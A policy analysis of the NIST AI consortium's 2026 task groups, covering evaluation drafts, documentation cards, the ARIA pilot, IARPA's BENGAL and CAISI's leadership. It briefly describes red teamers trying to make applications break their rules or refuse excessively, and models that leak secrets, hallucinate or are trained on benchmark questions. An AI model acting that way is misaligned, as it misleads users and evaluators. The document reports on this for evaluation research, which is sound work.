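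The zero draft is a general framework, so it can apply to many kinds of system and need not change every time a new test appears. But two laboratories could both follow it, choose different methods and get results that nobody can compare, which limits its contribution to the consortium's main purpose, a measurement science for AI. NIST described the task group more ambitiously, as providing "tools" to determine whether a system meets its requirements. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, from August 2026, that has a four-stage method for building customised tests.

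The members' role is also unclear, because NIST has not said whether the task group's members will write any of the text or only comment on it. Dunietz's slides in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* show the consortium as one of four sources of input, alongside email, which anyone can send, listening sessions run by outside organisations, and a standards coordination group.

### Documentation cards

The documentation work started with NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025). NIST took comments on it from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. The full draft followed in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments.

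A documentation card is a structured record that helps outsiders decide whether an AI product suits their purpose. The task group is to write templates for four kinds of card. In an invented example, a company sells a phone app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. Its cards could record where the data came from, what the model is for and what its tests left out, which are the sort of details Amironesei and Dunietz discuss.

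| Card | What it might record | Covered by the July 2026 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 40,000 leaf photographs from farms in four states; two plant pathologists labelled them; hardly any show wet leaves | Yes |
| Model | An image classifier trained on those photographs; meant for maize and soybeans; sometimes mistakes drought damage for blight | Yes |
| System | The app as a whole: the model, a filter that rejects blurred pictures, and advice on spraying | No |
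| TEVV | A test on 2,000 photographs from other farms; 91 per cent correct for maize and 78 per cent for soybeans; no test of the spraying advice | Only as information within the dataset and model records |

The system card may be the most useful to a farmer, who uses the app and not the bare model, but it is also the hardest to standardise. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters. That definition excludes the blurred-picture filter and the software that screens a chatbot's answers, so a model card can leave out some of the safeguards that users depend on. NIST considered including some of these components but found no principled way to do so without including the whole system, and it judged that documentation practices for whole systems were "less mature". The task group is supposed to base its templates on "existing best practices", but for systems it may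 have to develop those practices first.

Even a good template leaves companies a lot of choice about what to publish. Amironesei and Dunietz advise them to publish enough for outsiders to judge a product, but to omit private, proprietary and irrelevant information. Evaluation results can help attackers as well as honest customers. The draft's advice also depends on each organisation's objectives, so two companies using the same template could publish cards with quite different levels of detail.

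The cards resemble the voluntary reporting template that members of the old consortium discussed in 2024, though the template was for sharing how an organisation manages risk and a card describes a product. The two overlap somewhat, since a company can document in a card which risks it decided to accept, as Amironesei and Dunietz note. In describing the draft's background, they credit "community input" in general and do not mention the earlier template.

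### ARIA and the annotation group

The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group is to help build a tool kit for ARIA. Two years earlier, in May 2024 answers to questions about ARIA, NIST (2024) wrote that the consortium "may assist" in producing such evaluations at scale. ARIA was an internal NIST project, and NIST tests only applications that their owners submit.

Each application goes through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST gives it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire. Annotators read the conversations and label what went wrong or right, and NIST combines their labels with the testers' answers.

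*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three harmless scenarios, and NIST told the red teamers which more serious risk each represented. "TV Spoilers", in which an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, stood for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. "Meal Planner" stood for risks of personalisation, "such as harmful bias", and "Pathfinder", a travel planner, stood for the risk of confident false statements.

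The meal planner's fixed prompts began with hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then asked for versions for a vegetarian, for a budget under $50 and for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes containing ingredients the user could not eat. They could also succeed by making the application withhold a recipe it should have provided, because NIST also counted excessive refusal as a violation. These scenarios let NIST test applications without handling dangerous material, but an application that avoids revealing the ending of a television series won't necessarily withhold a recipe for a dangerous chemical.

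According to slides in NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, annotators first judged whether a risk was present and whether the application had broken a rule. They also labeled how useful the answers were, the quality of their content, the course of the conversation, and whether the application came across as confident, persuasive or unforthcoming. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. Of the annotations, 964 concerned risk and only 62 concerned the course of the conversation, so the pilot provides much better evidence about some labels than others.

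The risk labels were not easy to apply. In the "non-calibrated" judgements, annotators found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. The "calibrated" set had 49 violations and 218 judgements of no violation. Violations made up about 29 per cent of the clear answers in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. Calibration usually means that annotators compare their readings of the same cases until they apply a label consistently. The two sets may contain different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. Many of the testers were trying to cause failures, so neither figure is a failure rate for normal use.

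*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned the answers into scores. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk, and combined the answers in a "measurement tree". Each branch summarises the ones below it, so a reader can trace an overall score back to individual answers. The paper draws on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. The pilot report has 508 dialogues, and the paper's count is probably lower because it presents only three combinations of application and task.

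| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV summaries without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. For the meal planner, that was 6.30 from model testing, the average of the 9.00 annotators gave it for basic functionality and four lower scores. Averaging the three kinds of test would have given about 4.2. Taking the maximum stops a good result from hiding a bad one, but it also lets a few labels determine the overall score, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's worst scores came from small samples.

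The field testers were much happier with the meal planner, and their own answers resulted in a risk score of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users missed faults that annotators saw, that the application handled automated prompts badly, or that the prompts did not resemble real meal planning. The first explanation would mean the application needs work, while the last would mean the test needs to be changed.

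This is why validity is in the group's title. In the pilot, NIST used the word to mean how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. But the score must also be valid, meaning that it measures what NIST wants to know. Someone with coeliac disease may be pleased with a recipe that contains hidden gluten, and the questionnaire will record a success. An annotator might notice the gluten, but might also mark down an answer that served the user well.

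The pilot cannot show which application is best, because each of the three did a different task and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet calculated how uncertain the scores were. NIST also waited until testing had finished to match the questions to the quality it wanted to measure. Next time it plans to match them before testing, so that annotators' labels and users' questionnaires correspond better. Members of the task group could help by labeling the same conversations from the viewpoints of different industries and seeing where they disagree.

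### Ranking the gaps in evaluation

The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group has the most open-ended task. It will "identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions" in evaluation, using input from different types of organisation. NIST has not published a list of the gaps or the criteria for ranking them, but it probably has in mind problems like those seen in ARIA. One gap is the lack of a settled way to calculate the uncertainty of a score that combines questionnaires with expert labels. A barrier is the cost of employing people to test and annotate. An open question is how well results from a test environment predict what happens in use.

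Developers may train a model on the benchmark questions that evaluators later use to test it, which inflates its score. They may also improve the score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Greenberg and colleagues think measurement trees could reduce both problems, but the pilot did not test this.

Members may disagree about which problems to address first. A laboratory that compares models may want to start with leaked test questions, while a hospital may care more about whether a good result elsewhere will hold for its own patients. If NIST counted votes, the ranking would depend on which kinds of organisation had the most members. Publishing the priorities of each kind of organisation separately would be more useful.

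Consortium members did similar work in the May 2025 monitoring workshop, where they listed what they wanted to measure and what prevented them from measuring it. The new group extends that exercise from monitoring to the whole field of evaluation, though NIST did not present the group as a continuation of the workshop.

### BENGAL

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The agencies want to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to summarise information in many languages and put it in context. An analyst must be able to trace a claim to its source and rely on the model not to invent facts or reveal secrets.

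In the draft programme description, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), there were four problem areas:

- Bias that promotes or suppresses information and so misleads the analyst. IARPA included demographic, ideological and cultural bias, and also wanted models to offer contrasting views of the same event.
- Hallucinations, which are outputs with no basis in fact. Restricting a model to statements in trusted documents reduces them but also prevents it from drawing sensible conclusions, so IARPA wanted a way to stop one without losing the other.
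- Leaks of sensitive information. A user might ask a series of innocent questions and work out a secret from the answers. IARPA wanted tools to recognise this, and methods to make a trained model "unlearn" particular information.
- Unreliable or poisoned sources. An adversary could plant false material where a model will read it, and IARPA wanted models that could judge sources and still extract what was reliable.

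*Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (IARPA, 2023) compares the intended technology to a virus scanner. IARPA planned a twelve-month first phase and an optional second phase of the same length, with three rounds of testing in each and an independent team to check the results. Contractors would not get classified data and would instead have to imitate a setting in which only some users may see the secrets.

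IARPA later removed bias from its list of problem areas. IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), a summary from December 2023, gives the programme's aim as understanding models' "biases, threats and vulnerabilities". The later programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, omits biases from that aim and lists only the other three problem areas. MeriTalk reported that IARPA's director, Rick Muller, was still asking "what do bias effects look like" after the agency had chosen its contractors. IARPA has not explained the change. It may reflect the administration's policy, but contractors could choose their topics, so perhaps none of the successful proposals dealt with bias.

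NIST's description of the BENGAL task group lists four problems: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack. These roughly match the three areas IARPA kept, and neither list includes bias.

It is unclear what consortium members will do in this group. NIST wrote that the group "will team with IARPA", but IARPA does not mention NIST or the consortium on the programme page. The programme's contractors are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM and the universities of Pennsylvania and Southern California, with Los Alamos National Laboratory as the testing partner. IARPA stopped accepting proposals in February 2024. Other members may be able to compare methods with the contractors or suggest tests, but the consortium has not given them a new way to get IARPA funding.

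### The chemical and biological group

This is the only group NIST announced as a continuation. "Restarting" implies that the group had stopped, but the same organisations may not take part, and those that do may not start from the takeaways members presented in 2024.

The new remit looks narrower than the 2024 one, which covered threat modelling, capability assessment and evaluation methodology. According to NIST, members of the restarted group are to share what they have learned about new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field. That clearly includes evaluation methods and may include capability assessment, but the description omits threat modelling. CAISI and the agencies in TRAINS may be better placed to do that work, because some of the knowledge it requires is secret.

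Sharing insights could still be valuable. If one member tested models with written questions about laboratory work, and another watched volunteers carry out a harmless procedure with a model's help, they could compare results to learn whether the cheaper written test predicts the hands-on one. They could do this without sharing weapon scenarios or unreleased models. But NIST has not named a document or tool that this group will produce, though it has for the groups on documentation and annotation.

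### From five working groups to six task groups

NIST has not published a plan showing how the old groups relate to the new ones. The matches below are based on the groups' subjects, except where NIST announced a continuation.

| 2024 working group | Nearest task groups of 2026 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity; AI Documentation Cards | Resembles earlier work |
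| Synthetic content | None | No visible successor |
| Capability evaluations | Chemical and Biological Security; AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; AI TEVV Zero Draft | Explicitly continued for chemical and biological security; otherwise resembles earlier work |
| Red-teaming | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity, which uses red-team dialogues; BENGAL, on susceptibility to attack | Resembles earlier work, but no group of its own |
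| Safety and security | BENGAL, on leaks and attacks | Resembles a small part; no visible successor for the secure development of powerful models |

The chemical and biological group was not one of the five working groups, but its subject fits best under capability evaluations. Risk management and annotation are linked through the Generative AI Profile, which the old risk management group was concerned with. NIST planned in its *ARIA Design Document* to begin testing with the Profile's list of risks.

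Synthetic content is the clearest loss. NIST had listed technical measures for it among four possible topics for zero drafts, but chose testing and documentation. It cited stakeholders' input and the need to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, and said it might return to the other topics if it extended the pilot. NIST may therefore have passed over synthetic content for practical reasons.

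In July NIST said that "much" of the consortium's previous work would continue. The table supports this only if "work" means broad subjects, since four of the five old groups have at least a partial counterpart among the new ones. NIST has identified only one of members' 2024 projects that it is restarting, so "some", the word it used in May, describes the projects more accurately. Most of the new groups will help with programmes that NIST or IARPA started outside the consortium.

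FedScoop's view that NIST was moving away from safety fits the loss of a group for securing powerful models. But NIST still does safety work, contrary to the stronger criticism that it abandoned it. The consortium is again studying chemical and biological misuse, which was among the most serious dangers the old consortium studied. ARIA tests whether applications can resist attempts to break their rules, and BENGAL deals with leaks and deliberate attacks. The work has shifted away from what someone could do to other people with a powerful model and towards whether a system is reliable enough for the organisation that wants to use it.

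The words "risk" and "bias" also remain in the groups' titles, although NIST reportedly dropped "AI fairness" from the members' agreement in 2025. BENGAL's title is little evidence of a continuing concern with fairness, because the programme already had that name in 2023 and originally studied bias that misleads analysts, which the current descriptions don't mention. The annotation group is more closely connected to fairness, because the ARIA pilot used meal planning to represent harmful bias. NIST published the pilot report in November 2025, eight months after WIRED described the deletion, but it had planned the pilot in 2024, so the reference to harmful bias may only be left over from the earlier policy.

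## The consortium since August 2026

At the end of July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. By early December there was no public evidence that they had. Neither NIST nor any member is known to have announced a kickoff meeting, a task group's first call, a new member, a signed amendment or a publication by the renamed consortium. NIST's most recent known pages about the consortium are the member list and the application page, both updated on 20 October. The application page still showed that date on 23 November.

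### Signs of activity

NIST limits what members may say, so their silence is only weak evidence that the consortium has not restarted. But members are allowed to repost NIST's own announcements, so news of a public kickoff would probably have spread. NIST evidently did not publicise a restart, but it could have held a meeting that it announced only to members.

The October member list shows a few signs of administrative work. NIST may have admitted SpaceXAI, which is on the list, in the latest round, but the company could also have applied before the first deadline. If NIST built the list from completed amendments, which is a guess, most of the paperwork was done by October.

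The application form also has a federal approval number that expires on 30 September 2029. Such approvals last at most three years, so the government probably granted or renewed this one around September 2026. NIST can therefore keep recruiting for some time, although the approval may also cover other forms.

When NIST revised the application page in October, it left in the statement that the first review of new applicants "will begin in June 2026". Either nobody checked the schedule or the review had not gone far enough to be worth reporting. NIST also warned applicants that the consortium's activities could change with the priorities of the agency and the government, so even the six task groups may not be permanent.

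NIST had listed joint research under a "collaborative research plan" among the consortium's aims on the consortium's main page in March. No public version of that plan is known, though one with dates and expected results would answer many of these questions.

NIST continued to work on some of the task groups' subjects. It issued a draft framework for evaluating AI in August, and the comment period for its documentation draft closed in September. It is unclear how much consortium members contributed to either draft.

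NIST was also pursuing AI projects with other partners. In August it announced an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science to support the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NIST's part consists of two projects with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. One is to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other is to develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and similar systems and repair the damage. NIST did not mention the consortium in the announcement, although both projects serve one of the consortium's new aims, the adoption of American AI. The projects have a named partner and a two-year schedule, while the consortium has no comparable public targets.

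### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

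The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" without changing its meaning. Section 3 defines super intelligence as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The definition is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, summarises it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

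NIST had retitled its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the day after the order. On the consortium's application page, NIST now invites organisations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence" and asks for skills such as "Super Intelligence Metrology". But the page is still titled NIST AI Consortium, and the form still has a question about the "AI expertise" an applicant would bring. Mondaq reports that NIST has said it is working to update its communications, so the consortium may get a third name, though NIST has not announced one.

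Because the order's definition covers the same systems as before, the new wording does not by itself change the consortium's scope, but it could mislead applicants. A hospital that wants better tests for its diagnostic software might reasonably conclude from the application page that the consortium is not meant for organizations like it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every intellectual task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that no current model comes close. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

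Two other differences on the page are unrelated to the order. The first is in the statement of purpose. In July, NIST wrote that the consortium's methods would promote the "development and use" of AI, but on the application page it wrote only "development". This probably means little, since NIST refers to adoption and deployment further down.

NIST's list of the skills it wants from members has shrunk from 17 areas of expertise in 2023 to 11 on the application page. AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness are missing, which supports WIRED's report that NIST cut all three from the members' agreement in 2025. Trustworthy AI and red-teaming are also gone, though WIRED did not report them as deleted. These five omissions show that NIST did more than replace "AI" with "super intelligence". The current list includes security vulnerabilities, explainability and economic analysis. It is a guide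 for applicants, so a red-teaming company could still apply under testing or security.

The order does not require agencies to rewrite existing contracts, so the members' agreements remain valid without changes. NIST must write "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, but the only public statement it lets members make refers to the "NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium" and the "use of AI".

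### The centre's leaders, reports and budget

The order also explains the "Super Intelligence" in CAISI's new name, CAISSI, which was in use by 12 October. The centre's director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was acting director. This was presumably Arvind Raman, whom Boeckl's *NIST Organizational Updates* (2026) lists as NIST's director.

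The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed. Associated Press reported that in August members of Congress began to ask why. No explanation is public. The need to keep some results confidential does not explain the change, because the centre had the same need when it was still publishing.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers by August to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger government tester because a credible evaluation reassures customers, or because it prefers one federal examiner to many state ones. There is no public figure for what NIST spends on the consortium itself.

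Most of this concerns only CAISI. NIST appears to run the consortium directly, so a change of director at CAISI would not necessarily affect it. If Raman is CAISI's acting director, he leads both bodies, but he was already responsible for both as head of NIST.

The halt in publishing could matter more. The centre's staff wrote the March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems, the only recent NIST publication known to credit the consortium for a workshop. The Associated Press describes the halt both as covering the centre's research and as covering its reports on the safety of particular systems. If it covers only those safety reports, staff could still publish work like the March report. If it covers all research, the consortium has lost the only route by which its members' work is known to have reached the public since 2024.

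Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, behave in real use. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Consortium members could compare methods for examining all the steps, using agents already on the market, without needing secret information or unreleased models. The task group on evaluation methods would be the natural place for this work.

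### Officials who answer to the White House

On 12 October CNA, a Singapore news outlet, carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly with the department.

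In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Both describe the White House taking a larger part in running the centre, but they differ on how formal the change was. Neither mentions the consortium.

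The case against the move is that evaluators should not answer to people with a political interest in the result. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could have findings altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, had the broader concern that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, leaving consumer protection, privacy and civil rights in the background.

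Others saw a chance for the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument is serious because the centre plays a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, and a warning about a model is of little use if the people who can act on it receive it after the launch.

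Both could be right, since a centre with the president's attention may also find it harder to publish something he dislikes. A fair test would be whether it starts releasing evaluations again, including unfavourable ones. The October move cannot have caused the halt, which had begun by August. Joint management could have caused it, because Lutnick's invitation dates from about April, but there is no evidence that it did.

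The move could make the consortium's separation from the centre more important. Its members include universities and civil rights groups that study the subjects Toh thought were being neglected, and they have contracts with NIST. If CAISI's work becomes more secret, the consortium would be one of the few places in the federal government where such organisations could still help develop tests. But the consortium has published too little to make up for the loss of the centre's public reports.

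### Congress and the Super Intelligence Force

The consortium still depends mainly on NIST's general legal powers and on policies that a president can withdraw. Executive Order 14434 could lead to a change in the law. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems, along with any necessary changes to existing statutes. It is not known whether he met the deadline.

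Mondaq expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of the laws NIST cites for the consortium, and the provisions that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most powerful models, a "measurement science for super intelligence" would no longer clearly include a bank's lending software or a farmer's crop app. A broader definition could include both. The existing definition applies until Congress changes it.

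The White House's Super Intelligence Force could also give the consortium work. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. The group asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biological and other dual-use applications, and risks in the control of models and accountability for them.

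The second subject overlaps with the work of the consortium's chemical and biological group, which includes people who could help with such a report. There is no known plan to involve them. It is also unclear whether any pending bill or appropriation would give the consortium its own mandate or money. Congress's questions in August and OpenAI's funding request were both about the centre.
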